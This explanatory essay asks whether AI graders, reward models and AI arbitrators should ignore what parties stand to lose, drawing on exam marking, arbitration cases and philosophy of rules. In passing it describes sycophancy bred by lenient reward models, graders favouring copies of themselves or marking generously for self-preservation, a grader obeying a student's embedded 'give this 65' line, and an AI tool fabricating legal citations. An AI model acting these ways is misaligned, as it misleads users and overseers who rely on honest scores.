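# Should AI Judges and Graders Ignore What the Parties Stand to Lose?

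## What it means for a judge or grader to ignore the stakes

The stakes of a ruling by a judge, examiner or arbitrator are what an affected party will gain or lose from it, such as a home, a certificate or a sum of money. The merits are the facts and standards that should decide the ruling. A stakes-blind judge gives the same ruling whatever the stakes, while an outcome-sensitive judge lets the consequences for the parties affect it. The choice between them is an old problem in law and in examining, and it now arises for software too. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, score essays and other models' answers, and AI tools help draft awards in commercial disputes.

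Advice to ignore the stakes means different things depending on what the stakes might affect. Suppose a student's exam answer is worth 64 marks, the pass mark is 65, and the marker knows that the student will lose a scholarship by failing. That knowledge could change how carefully the marker reads, what mark the answer gets, where the pass mark is set, or what happens to the student after a fail.

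### Care, finding, threshold and remedy

Care is the least controversial of the four. If a script scores 64, the pass mark is 65, and a scholarship depends on the result, the script should obviously be considered for a second reading. Ignoring the stakes here would mean giving every script the same attention. The exam board would have to pay for a second marker even on scripts at 30 and 90, or refuse one for the script at 64.

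A second reading may not help the student, since the second marker may think the answer worth 62. But a board's choice of which scripts to re-mark can bias the results even when every marker is honest. Suppose it re-marks all the 64s and none of the 65s. Some of the 64s rise to 66 and pass, while the 65s that a second marker would have lowered to 63 still pass. The result is leniency, a shift in verdicts that favours the people being judged even though the merits haven't changed. Appeals have the same bias, because students who are happy with their marks don't appeal. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, report that 51% of 69 appeals against Estonian school-leaving essay marks in 2023 led to a higher score, as did 60% of 96 in 2024. They read these figures as a sign of inconsistent marking.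 They also have other evidence of it, since two markers score each essay blind, and in 2024 their scores differed enough to require a third marker on 8.5% of 7,672 essays.

The finding is the judgment of what is true, which here is the mark. If the marker writes 65 for the sake of the scholarship, the finding has changed although the student's answer has not. A simple test of stakes-blindness is to give a marker the same script with and without the note about the scholarship and compare the marks. Markers may find it hard to ignore the stakes because much of marking is a matter of judgment. Under the Estonian rubric, they have to decide whether a title is "captivating" and whether the vocabulary is "rich and unique". A marker who has just read about the scholarship can resolve such doubts in the student's favour and sincerely believe that the title was captivating.

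Changing the threshold leaves a student's mark at 64 but changes the mark needed to pass. A threshold is how strong a finding must be to trigger a decision, such as the pass mark in an exam or the standard of proof in a court. The board might set one pass mark for everybody by weighing the harm of failing a competent student against the harm of passing an incompetent one, a comparison for which decision theory has a formula. Or it might keep the general pass mark at 65 but accept 64 from students who stand to lose a scholarship. Both policies take the stakes into account, but only the second gives identical scripts different results. Somebody who wants the board to ignore the stakes may object only to the second.

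Finally, there is the remedy, which is what happens after the decision. Once the student has failed with 64, the school could offer a resit before the scholarship comes up for renewal, or the scholarship fund could forgive one failed paper. Ignoring the stakes here means treating a student who loses a scholarship exactly like one who loses nothing. The marker usually has no say in the remedy, so telling the marker to ignore the scholarship doesn't settle whether the school or the fund should ignore it too.

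### What AI systems judge, and who is affected

An AI grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores or judges work by people or other models. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for documenting such judges, sorts their uses into preparing data, training models and evaluating them. A reward model is a model whose scores developers use to train another model. The people with something at stake differ from use to use.

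| Job | Subject of the ruling | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|
| Exam grader | A student's answer | The student; other candidates for the same places; colleges and employers that rely on the certificate |
| Grader of other models' answers | Answers from one model, or from several side by side | The developers; the model, which may lose its place in a product; people who later rely on it |
| Reward model | Answers that a model gives during training | The model being trained; its users; third parties |
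| Arbiter of disputes | One party's claim against another | Both parties, and anyone whose money or work depends on the result |

In a dispute over money, leniency towards one side comes at the other's expense, and the other side is there to complain. But a generous exam mark harms people who will probably never hear of it, such as the candidate who came next on the list for the scholarship.

The reward model's job is the least familiar of these. During training, a model writes answers to a prompt and the reward model gives each one a number. The training procedure then makes the first model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. A low score changes how the model will behave, rather than taking something away from it as a fail takes away a scholarship. Whether a model can have interests at all is disputed, but its users plainly have them. If the scores favour pleasing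 answers over accurate ones, users get sycophancy, which may harm them more than they notice. People outside the conversation have interests too, such as the employer who will read a misleading job reference that a user asked the model to help with. A habit of generous scoring in training can carry over into every conversation the finished model has, whereas one generous exam mark affects only a single candidate and that candidate's rivals.

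A developer has counterparts to all four of the marker's options. It can have people check doubtful scores (care), change the scores (finding), move the cut-off below which it discards an answer (threshold), or adjust how much a given score changes the model (remedy).

### Stakes, sympathy and "outcome reward"

Being influenced by the stakes is different from being influenced by sympathy for a party's character. Two students might each have 64 marks and the same scholarship to lose, but one is courteous and works nights to support a family, while the other has been rude to the staff all year. A marker who passes only the courteous one is responding to character, since both have the same amount to lose. To isolate the effect of the stakes, an experiment can keep the student the same and vary the scholarship. If it changes both at once, by comparing a likeable party with much to lose to an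 unpleasant party with little, it cannot show which difference influenced the judge.

In some cases the consequences are part of the merits. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, describes a South African dispute between parents over whether to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. A court cannot ignore how the move would affect the children, because that is a large part of what the parents are asking it to decide. Designing an AI grader raises a similar issue. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that summaries of medical records carry far higher stakes than summaries of book reviews, so the criteria for scoring them will differ. If the criteria include a heavy penalty for a wrong dose, a grader that applies it is following the merits. The grader would be outcome-sensitive if it went easier on a wrong dose because the summarising tool's developer was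 about to lose a contract.

In machine learning, an "outcome reward" is a score for a model's final answer rather than for the steps that led to it. A model that reaches the right number through faulty algebra gets the full outcome reward. The term can be confusing here because "outcome" means the answer, not the score's effects on anyone. A grader that checks only final answers can therefore be stakes-blind.

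### Where AI already marks and arbitrates

New Zealand students must pass a writing test as part of the literacy and numeracy requirement for any certificate under NCEA, the national school qualification. About 15,000 students in the last two years of school had not met that requirement by the end of 2025, according to the national broadcaster (RNZ, *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students*, 2026). The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used AI to help mark the writing test since 2025, mainly to return results sooner (NZQA, *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*). More than 55,000 students sat the test in May 2025 (NZQA, *Embracing AI in student assessments*, 2025).

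The authority's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, told RNZ (2025) that the software would do the "first sweep", that people would re-mark work on either side of the pass line, and that the human mark would prevail. Forty-three experienced markers scored 20,128 responses without seeing the software's marks. NZQA said it concentrated on the boundary because a mark there matters most to the student and because the software agreed less well with human markers in that range. The stakes therefore helped decide which responses got extra care, but the markers still judged each one on its merits. Re-marking on both sides of the line also avoided the bias toward passing that comes from re-reading only the fails. However, a marker who knew how NZQA chose the scripts could guess that most of them lay close to the line. For the May 2026 test, NZQA added a sample of scripts with low and high scores, which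 makes that guess less reliable.

A second reading can change a script's mark. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), an independent evaluation, compared the software with blind human markers on the scripts that NZQA picked for checking in 2026. On a total out of 16, the two marks were identical for 40.1% of responses and within one point for 84.5%. The sample leaned towards difficult scripts, so agreement across all scripts may well be higher. Dong and Darr judged the software fit for continued use and suggested that NZQA could reconsider how many scripts near the cutoff it re-marks. But the student with 64 is only one point short of the scholarship, so even a small difference between markers could matter.

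Other countries give AI less of a role in deciding the final mark. Singapore's education ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers give feedback on geography essays, with other subjects to follow (Tushara, 2026, *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*). In Estonia, Karjus and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Google on essays from a trial exam and found them comparable to human markers. The European Union's AI Act classes exam marking as high-risk, and Karjus and colleagues take this to rule out fully automated marking of important exams without meaningful human control. The law therefore requires more care when the stakes are high, but it doesn't require more generous marking.

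Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR) opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes without live testimony. According to AAA-ICDR (2025), its developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. It now takes commercial cases as well, and both sides must opt in. According to the service's web page, *AI Arbitrator*, the software summarises each side's submissions and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. The parties never see the draft or the analysis behind it.

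With this division of labour, stakes could influence the award at two points. The human arbitrator may weigh them when revising the draft. They may also have influenced the draft already. If past arbitrators tended to favour the party with more to lose, a model trained on their awards could learn the same tendency without anyone intending it. Neither AAA-ICDR document addresses this possibility.

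In a Canadian case, the human part of the arrangement failed. The operator of a residence for adults in Montreal claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the operator's association had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. The governing agreement forbade him to alter its terms, so he could not relax the deadline however large the loss. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). The articles and precedents that the arbitrator relied on did not exist, and Sheehan concluded that he had delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to review the result. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that the arbitrator disputes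 this. He said afterwards that he had written the award himself and had asked the tool only for supporting authorities, which he did not check. Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and he left open the possibility that an award could stand if AI played only a minor part in it. In terms of the scholarship example, the arbitrator took too little care, and Sheehan thought that more care might have changed the result.

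The judgment also touches on whether a machine could take account of stakes. Sheehan lists a lack of discretion and human values among the risks of AI in court. He writes that judges must sometimes consider the circumstances of the parties, while computer programs follow a programmed logic to a predetermined result. That fairly describes a program that checks whether a notice arrived within 90 days, but it fits language models badly. The next item on his list describes AI as a statistical process that reproduces whatever is most probable in context. If a language model receives a note about a scholarship along with the exam answer, the note is part of that context, and the model may well give a different mark because of it.

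## The case for ruling without regard to the stakes

Under *Oaths of justices and judges* in the United States Code (2016), every federal judge swears to administer justice "without respect to persons" and to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich". According to the Supreme Court of the United States, these words go back to the Judiciary Act of 1789. "Respect" here means partiality, as in the command in Leviticus that judges should neither favour the poor nor defer to the mighty.

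The oath doesn't mention stakes, but in a dispute over money, what people stand to lose depends largely on how much they have. A debt of 3,000 dollars in rent could ruin a poor tenant and barely trouble a rich one. A judge who found for that reason that the poor tenant owed only 2,000 would be treating the poor and the rich unequally, even if the motive was kind and a rich tenant facing eviction would have got the same treatment.

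At the 2005 Senate hearing on his nomination as Chief Justice, John Roberts compared judges to baseball umpires, who "don't make the rules, they apply them" (excerpted in U.S. Courts' *Chief Justice Roberts Statement*). An umpire calls a strike when the batter swings and misses, or doesn't swing at a pitch that passes through a defined zone over the plate, and that zone is the same in a practice game as on the last pitch of a championship.

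Critics find the comparison too simple. *Roberts on the Umpire Analogy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, retells an old story about three umpires that Senator John Cornyn put to Roberts at the hearing. One calls balls and strikes "as they are", another calls them as he sees them, and the last says they "ain't nothin' 'til I call 'em". The last umpire has a point, since a pitch counts as a strike only once somebody calls it, just as a defendant owes damages only once a court rules. But having the power to decide the call gives an umpire no reason to check the score first.

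Barack Obama, then a senator, voted against Roberts and proposed a different standard. He said that precedent and legal rules settle most cases, but that in the rest the "last mile" depends on a judge's values and empathy. Confirmation Tales' *The Umpire Strikes Back*, which defends Roberts's comparison of judges to umpires, calls this standard "convoluted". But the comparison only describes an impartial judge and doesn't explain why anybody who cares about people's welfare should want one.

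### No fourth strike

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) gives a reason for ruling without regard to the stakes that even someone who judges everything by its consequences can accept. He is defending utilitarianism, the view that what matters is the effect on people's welfare, against the objection that it would permit punishing the innocent whenever that did some good. He imagines a son asking his father why a man called J is in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank. If the son asked why people put each other in jail at all, the father would talk about keeping everyone safe. Rawls assigns the first question to the judge, who looks back at what J did, and the second to the legislator, who looks ahead to what prisons will achieve.

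Rawls calls an activity a practice if its rules create the roles and moves within it. Striking out, unlike throwing a ball, is possible only in a game of baseball. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole on this occasion, people would take the request as a joke. The batter can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but that is an argument for changing the rules and has no bearing on whether the batter is out.

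Exams work in much the same way. People can write essays and judge them without an exam, but a student can't score 64 or fail unless there is an exam with marks and a pass line. The exam board, like a legislator, should think hard about consequences when it decides how difficult the paper will be, where to put the pass mark and which excuses to accept. The marker then applies the marking scheme to the script. A student who asks for a 65th mark because a scholarship depends on it isn't claiming that the answer deserves 65, so the request is like the batter's. A marker who thinks scholarship holders should have an easier time can write to the board, but still gives the script 64.

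The board might reply by giving markers the discretion they want. Rawls tests such a proposal by describing it as a public institution and asking how it would work. He imagines "telishment", a system in which officials may frame an innocent man during a crime wave if they think the example will do good. He asks who would check the officials, and he points out that people would no longer know whether a convict was guilty. An exam whose published rules let markers add marks wherever they expected good to come of it would have similar problems. Candidates would write about their hardships at the top of the script, and the board would struggle to tell whether a marker had added marks out of kindness or corruption.

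Rawls's argument shows that a marker shouldn't add the mark without authority, but it leaves open whether the board should grant that authority. Practices can include discretion, and Rawls mentions judges who may choose a penalty within limits. Course notes on Rawls from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a similar doubt about whether concern for consequences would lead people to adopt rules of punishment based only on guilt. Rawls also accepts that some rules are just rules of thumb, which people can drop when they don't help. If a developer asks a language model which of two draft emails to send, there may be no practice involved, only a choice to get right. The case for stakes-blind grading therefore needs reasons why a board or a developer would do better to withhold the discretion.

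### Equal work and what a grade tells other people

One reason to ignore the stakes is fairness between candidates. Suppose two students hand in answers worth 64. One will lose a scholarship by failing, and the marker knows it. The other will lose an apprenticeship that matters just as much, but hasn't told anyone. If the marker passes only the scholarship holder, nothing in the two answers can justify the different results.

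Someone who wants the stakes to count could reply that the two cases would be alike if the marker knew about both losses, so the board should ask every candidate. The board would then have to investigate the private affairs of 10,000 students to mark an essay. Even if it did this perfectly, a third student with 64 marks and nothing in particular to lose would fail for work that earned the other two a pass. Whether that is unfair depends on what the exam is for. If it certifies how well people write, then only the quality of their writing should determine whether they pass.

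Other people also rely on the certificate. Rawls compares punishment to a price system and says that punishing the innocent would be like changing prices at random and telling customers the price after they had agreed to buy. Grades can become less useful in a similar way. If markers added three marks to every script, colleges would soon learn to subtract three, but if markers add three only for students with a lot to lose, a college can't tell whether a 67 is inflated. It may then doubt students who earned their 67 too.

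One extra mark given out of concern for the stakes matters, even though honest markers often disagree by that much. Their disagreements go in both directions and tend to even out over many students, while marks added out of concern for the stakes only raise scores, and nobody reading a certificate can tell whether its holder received them.

### Consequences out of sight

Judges and markers are also badly placed to know what their rulings will do. The marker with the scholarship note knows what one student stands to lose. But if the fund has a fixed number of scholarships, letting this student keep one means turning away someone whose circumstances aren't in the note. The fund may allow a single failed paper, in which case the extra mark achieves nothing. Or the student may go on to struggle in a course that a fail would have kept them out of.

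The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin made a general argument of this kind, which Rawls quotes in a footnote. Austin thought people should judge conduct by rules based on its usual effects. Where a good rule already existed, working out the consequences of each act separately would waste effort, and the calculation would probably be faulty "if it were done on the spur of the occasion". Austin allowed people to calculate consequences in rare, unforeseen cases.

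An AI grader may know even less than a human marker. It sees only the text it is given, and it often can't check whether the scholarship exists. The person who supplied the text may have a reason to exaggerate. But some consequences are immediate and easy to predict, such as eviction after a court grants a landlord possession of a flat. A system with access to the fund's rules and waiting list might predict the effects of a fail quite well. The argument from ignorance is a good one for most graders today, but it would weaken if they knew more, unlike the arguments about equal work and honest grades.

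### When many people depend on the guilty party

If a judge did know all the consequences and counted them, a party whose loss would hurt many other people would have an advantage over a party who would suffer alone. US policy on prosecuting companies shows how this can happen. Since 1999, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors to consider the harm to shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong before charging a company. Lawyers call such harms collateral consequences.

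A ruling can do real harm. In 2002 prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron, with obstruction of justice. After a jury convicted the firm, it stopped auditing public companies, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other work. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

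But taking employees into account also helps the companies that employ the most people. In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid about $1.9 billion under an agreement that deferred prosecution and spared it a conviction. The next year, Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the economy. He later insisted that no bank was beyond prosecution. Still, prosecuting a money-transfer shop with four employees could never have raised concerns about the economy. If larger companies are treated more leniently, a company can reduce its punishment for wrongdoing by growing.

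These prosecutors were deciding whether to charge a company and what to accept in place of a trial, not what the company had done. HSBC still had to admit the facts. If a jury reasoned the same way about guilt, the public wouldn't even learn that the large company had broken the law.

AI graders that test other models face the same danger. Suppose one is checking two medical chatbots for dangerous dosage errors, and 10 million people use the first while 5,000 use the second. A grader that gave weight to the disruption of withdrawing a chatbot would go easier on the popular one, even though each of its faults could reach 2,000 times as many people. In principle the grader should also count the harm from those faults, but the disruption is obvious before the test begins, whereas the test still has to find the faults.

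### What developers ask of models that grade models

A model that grades other models may have to judge a copy of itself, which is like judging its own case. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The company asks Claude in it to evaluate and monitor other models, including its own copies and successors, as instructed and without special leniency. This instruction doesn't explicitly cover the opposite error, in which a model marks its copies down to appear impartial. A grader that ignored the stakes entirely would avoid both errors.

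OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent document, reaches a similar position through general rules. It forbids models to pursue self-preservation, which would rule out marking generously to stay in use. It also asks that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question, and that people who want a critique of their work get constructive feedback rather than flattery. It rules out even white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model may be sympathetic, but it shouldn't promise that she will just to calm the user.

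In another of OpenAI's examples, a user demands that the model take a side in a debate and says that otherwise "I will get punished". In OpenAI's approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and announces that it landed on yes. The model responds to the threatened punishment by giving the user an answer, but it still doesn't judge the debate.

OpenAI also tells its models to treat quoted text as information with no authority to give orders. A model sorting blog comments should still mark a spam comment as spam even if it contains a line telling language models that it isn't. The same rule would stop an AI grader from obeying a student who wrote "please give this 65" on the script. It may not stop the grader from being influenced by the scholarship, because the scholarship is information, which the grader is allowed to use. A developer who wants the scholarship to have no effect on the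 mark should say so in the grading instructions.

High stakes do matter elsewhere in the *Model Spec*, where OpenAI wants its models to be more careful and more open about their uncertainty when a mistake could cause real harm. In the scholarship example, that would mean rereading the script or reporting that 64 is a close call. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes concerning grading for the August 2026 version of the *Model Spec*.

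OpenAI has its models follow a ranked set of instructions for a reason close to Rawls's point about judges and legislators. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A grader that drops its marking scheme to get a good result likewise takes over a decision that belonged to whoever wrote the scheme.

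When OpenAI tests whether its models comply with the *Model Spec*, it gives the grader model a short rubric for each prompt. In one test, a user wants three romantic versions of a poem to choose from, but the rubric accepts only a single haiku, presumably because a higher-ranking instruction allowed just one. A grader that took the user's love life into account might pass a reply with three poems, but that reply fails under the rubric. OpenAI found that such rubrics made the grading more accurate and required little human effort.

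### Rule-worship

Failing a reply because it contains the three poems that the user wanted can look pedantic. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a more serious version of this complaint in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He thought that if a rule is meant to do good, and somebody knows that breaking it this once would do more good, obeying it is superstitious "rule-worship". The Montreal arbitration, where a large claim failed because of a missed deadline, shows how much this could cost a party. If the health authority had already known all about the dispute, the deadline would have served no purpose in that case, and enforcing it would have looked like rule-worship.

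Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, replied to this kind of objection in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He granted that following any rule will sometimes give a worse result than acting directly on its purpose. A restaurant that bans dogs to prevent annoyance will turn away some well-behaved dogs. But if the doorman may admit every dog that he thinks won't annoy anyone, the restaurant has in effect replaced its rule with the doorman's opinion. The rule is worth having if relying on the doorman's judgment would lead to more mistakes, or worse ones, than following the rule.

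Some invented numbers show how this might work for exams. Suppose that 1,000 students ask for an extra mark because of what they will lose, and that granting it would do more good than harm in 50 of these cases. A marker who refuses them all makes 50 mistakes. A marker with discretion wrongly refuses 5 of the 50 and wrongly grants 150 other requests, making 155 mistakes. The strict rule produces fewer mistakes, but if each wrongful refusal is four times as bad as each wrongful extra mark, it does more harm, 200 units against 170. So whether Schauer's defence supports a strict rule depends on how often the judge is wrong about exceptions and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

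In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia favored clear general rules over case-by-case balancing, partly because they make the law predictable and let people see that courts treat like cases alike. He also thought that judges find it easier to make an unpopular decision when they can point to a firm rule, as a marker who has to fail a scholarship student can point to the marking scheme. A firm rule might also help an AI grader that has learned in training to please people, although the model may not follow a rule given in its prompt. Scalia admitted that every rule fits some cases badly and that judges could never avoid balancing entirely.

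Rawls also concedes that a utilitarian would want every practice to excuse people when the consequences of following its rules would be extremely severe, and to leave some room for good sense in hard cases. This exception is much narrower than a licence to do whatever seems best on the whole. It is meant for circumstances that the rule-makers could not be expected to spell out. If a marker discovered that a candidate's life was in danger, nobody would want the marker to keep marking. A lost scholarship is harder to fit under the exception, because the board knew when it set the pass mark that some of the students who failed would lose one.

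## The case for letting the stakes count

Rule-makers can plan only for the cases they think of. Aristotle argues in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that every law has to be general, but that for some matters no general rule is always right. A sensible lawgiver therefore writes down what holds for most cases, knowing that it will go wrong in a few. When one of those comes up, the judge should fill the gap "just as the lawgiver himself would do if he were present". Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the outline of each stone.

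Aristotle gives an example in the *Rhetoric*, which is reprinted in *The Complete Aristotle*. Legislators who punish wounding with a weapon can't list every kind and size of weapon, because a lifetime would be too short. They have to write in broad terms, so a man who hits somebody while wearing a ring may be guilty under the wording. Equity would let him off. The stakes are a good reason to look twice at his case, though they don't make it exceptional, since a ring isn't a weapon whatever the penalty. If the penalty were a small fine, few people would ask whether the lawgiver had meant to include rings.

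Sometimes nobody foresaw the loss. A judge who sent someone with lung disease to prison for fraud in 2018 did not mean to expose them to a deadly epidemic. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many American prisoners asked for compassionate release, which lets a court shorten a sentence for extraordinary reasons. In *Grappling with Judicial Discretion in Complex Times*, Weber (2025) describes how district judges had to fill gaps in untested law, and points out that discretion let them consider harm to the prisoners and their communities.

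The student who will lose a scholarship by scoring 64 has a weaker claim, because the exam board foresaw such losses. Aristotle's lawgiver, if present, would presumably set the threshold at 65 again. A student who scored 64 because a fire alarm ended the exam 20 minutes early would have a much better case.

In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes the idea further, connecting Greek equity with the Roman Stoic Seneca's defence of mercy. In an older Greek idea of justice, a wrong called for an equal harm in return. Nussbaum's judge also wants to know how the offender came to do wrong, and follows the story of the offender's life much as a novel reader does. Such a judge sees how easily bad circumstances can damage people, and so is inclined to punish less.

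This kind of mercy mostly depends on what has already happened to the offender, whereas the stakes are what the offender could still lose. A judge might know all about the poverty that led to a theft and nothing about the job the thief will lose. Still, both require the judge to consider a particular person. The philosopher William Ransome sees a conflict between mercy and justice, because a just penalty is proportionate to the crime and a merciful one is smaller. Aristotle's equity avoids this conflict, because he thought the equitable result was the just one, which the general rule had failed to produce.

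### Where the law already weighs consequences

The law often tells courts to consider what a ruling will do to the parties. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), people living near a cement plant outside Albany sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. New York's highest court agreed that the plant was a nuisance. Under its earlier decisions, the neighbours could then have won an injunction, a court order stopping the nuisance, even if it would cost the owner far more than the neighbours were losing. But more than $45 million had been invested in the plant, which employed over 300 people, while the trial court had put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000. The court let the plant keep running if its owner paid the neighbours for those losses. Courts make this comparison when deciding whether to grant an injunction, and lawyers call it the balance of hardships.

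Even in custody disputes, where judges must do what is best for the child, some consequences don't count. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a Florida court had taken a young girl away from her white mother because the mother had married a Black man and the court expected other people's prejudice to hurt the child. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It accepted that the prejudice might be real but held that the law could not give effect to it.

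In proportionality review, a court assesses whether a measure harms someone too much for what it achieves. In *Manchester City Council v Pinnock* (2010), the UK Supreme Court held that a tenant facing eviction by a council can ask the court to consider whether losing the home would be proportionate. Cleveland Pinnock still lost his home because of his family's long record of crime and antisocial behaviour.

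The risk of deportation can affect a sentence too. In *R v Pham* (2013), a Canadian court had sentenced a non-citizen to two years in prison for marijuana offences. Nobody had mentioned at sentencing that a two-year term would take away his right to appeal against deportation. The Supreme Court of Canada shortened the sentence by one day. It also warned judges not to impose artificially short sentences to get around Parliament's immigration policy.

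An AI arbitrator that ignored hardship in a case like *Boomer* would be misapplying the law, so an instruction to ignore the stakes can't be right for every ruling. But these cases don't justify a marker turning 64 into 65, because the New York and Canadian courts considered the stakes without denying that the plant polluted or that Pham was guilty.

### Empathy on the bench

Aristotle was writing about rules that are clear but give a bad result. Judges also face hard cases, where the law gives no clear answer, and the legal philosopher Roger Shiner argues that these raise a different issue from equity. Barack Obama's "last mile", where a judge's values and empathy come in, concerns hard cases. While looking for a new Supreme Court justice in 2009, he described empathy as "understanding and identifying with people's hopes and struggles". The law professor Steven Calabresi accused him of wanting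 to tear off Justice's blindfold so that judges could rule for whomever they empathised with most.

Colby (2012), in *In Defense of Judicial Empathy*, replies that such critics have confused empathy with sympathy, which means feeling sorry for someone. He uses "empathy" to mean the ability to see a situation as another person sees it and to grasp what they feel, and a judge can do that for both sides. He thinks judges need empathy to follow the law, because so much legal doctrine requires courts to decide what is reasonable or to balance one burden against another.

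A case from 2009 illustrates his point. Officials at an Arizona school had searched the underwear of a 13-year-old girl, Savana Redding, for ibuprofen tablets. Whether the search was constitutional depended on whether it was reasonable, and that depended partly on how intrusive it was. Before the decision came out, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg told a reporter that her male colleagues had never been a 13-year-old girl. The court ruled eight to one that the search was unconstitutional. A judge who thought the search was much like changing for gym class would have misjudged the burden on Redding, and so might have reached the wrong legal conclusion.

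Colby argues that judges who see themselves as neutral umpires give extra weight, without noticing, to the interests of people whose point of view comes naturally to them. His ideal judge makes a deliberate effort to understand everyone else.

Orin Kerr, a colleague of Colby's, made a more careful criticism than Calabresi did. Kerr says that when the legal arguments in a hard case favour one side by 55 to 45, one kind of judge will rule for that side, while another will treat the case as open and choose the result he or she prefers. He thought Obama wanted the second kind. On Colby's account, though, empathy matters earlier, when the judge weighs the arguments, because a judge who misunderstands one side's burden may mistake a 45 for a 55.

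This is a good argument for telling a judge about the stakes wherever the legal test depends on them. It doesn't apply to the student's essay, because whether the vocabulary is "rich and unique" doesn't depend on whether a scholarship is at stake. It also doesn't favour the weaker party as such, because a judge with Colby's kind of empathy would also have to understand a landlord who needs the rent to pay a mortgage.

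### Equitable and codified justice

Supporters of equity worry that AI will leave less room for it. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) distinguish equitable justice, which relies on a judge's discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which puts standardisation first. Codified justice is older than AI. Their examples include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use to decide disability claims, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. AI makes codified justice cheaper and gives it at least the appearance of impartiality, so Re and Solow-Niederman expect courts to use more of it.

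They also expect people's values to change along with the technology. Some American states define murder partly by whether the killer had a "malignant heart", which takes moral judgment to decide. If software could handle everything else in a murder trial quickly and accurately, that requirement would start to look inefficient because it slowed the trial down. Legislators might then replace it with something easier to measure, even if nobody had decided that moral judgment was worthless.

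The Jotwell review finds a similar tension in soccer. Video evidence generally settles factual questions such as whether the ball crossed the line, but referees still decide penalties and sendings-off, using video only as a guide. The reviewer suspects that this is because the consequences are more severe. A sending-off also depends on a sense of what the foul deserved, which video can't measure.

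Re and Solow-Niederman wrote before chatbots could look beyond the boxes on a form, read a plea for leniency and answer it thoughtfully. Yet when the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4 a war crimes appeal, it followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, unlike the human judges in an earlier experiment. Their paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), suggests that judges' departures from strict rules may be essential to judging rather than a flaw in it. That suggestion comes from a summary of the paper that they had another language model, Claude, draft and then lightly edited. Claude had written that GPT-4 could be valuable in cases where emotion might cloud human judgment, and they added that they doubted there were many such cases.

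In a 2026 lecture, Posner said that law students apply rules as rigidly as the AI models do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he thinks the models learn an "official story" from published opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out much of what influenced the judge.

His question has force only if judges depart from the rules because they have more experience, and if that experience makes them better at knowing when to do so. Experience could also make them more comfortable with their own biases, and a judge who goes easier on a likeable war criminal isn't obviously wiser than a student who doesn't. The experiment is also weak support for letting the stakes count, because it varied the defendant's character rather than what he stood to lose.

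Simon (2026), a federal trial judge, concedes in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion* that advanced AI might one day decide all like cases alike, which human judges can't. He still thinks too much would be lost by giving up discretion, which lets judges solve problems fairly and helps the law develop. If no judge ever hesitated to apply a harsh rule, legislators would have one fewer sign that it needed changing.

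Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute that a machine could simply read off what a rule means. They use an old example, a park sign that says "no vehicles". A baby stroller is a vehicle by a dictionary definition, but someone who thinks about what the sign is meant to prevent would let it in. A language model can estimate what most people would say, but its answer depends on how much context it gets, and somebody has to choose that context. Pruss and Allen argue that this choice involves values, and that using a model hides it in the training data and engineers' decisions.

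If Pruss and Allen are right, a stakes-blind AI judge may not be as neutral as it looks, because whoever leaves the parent's difficulties out of the prompt has already made a judgment about the stroller. But they want people to make value judgments openly, and don't conclude that AI should weigh the stakes. They say that a judge who handed the final decision to a model would fail in her duty, just as if she had flipped a coin.

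### Can an AI system give someone a hearing?

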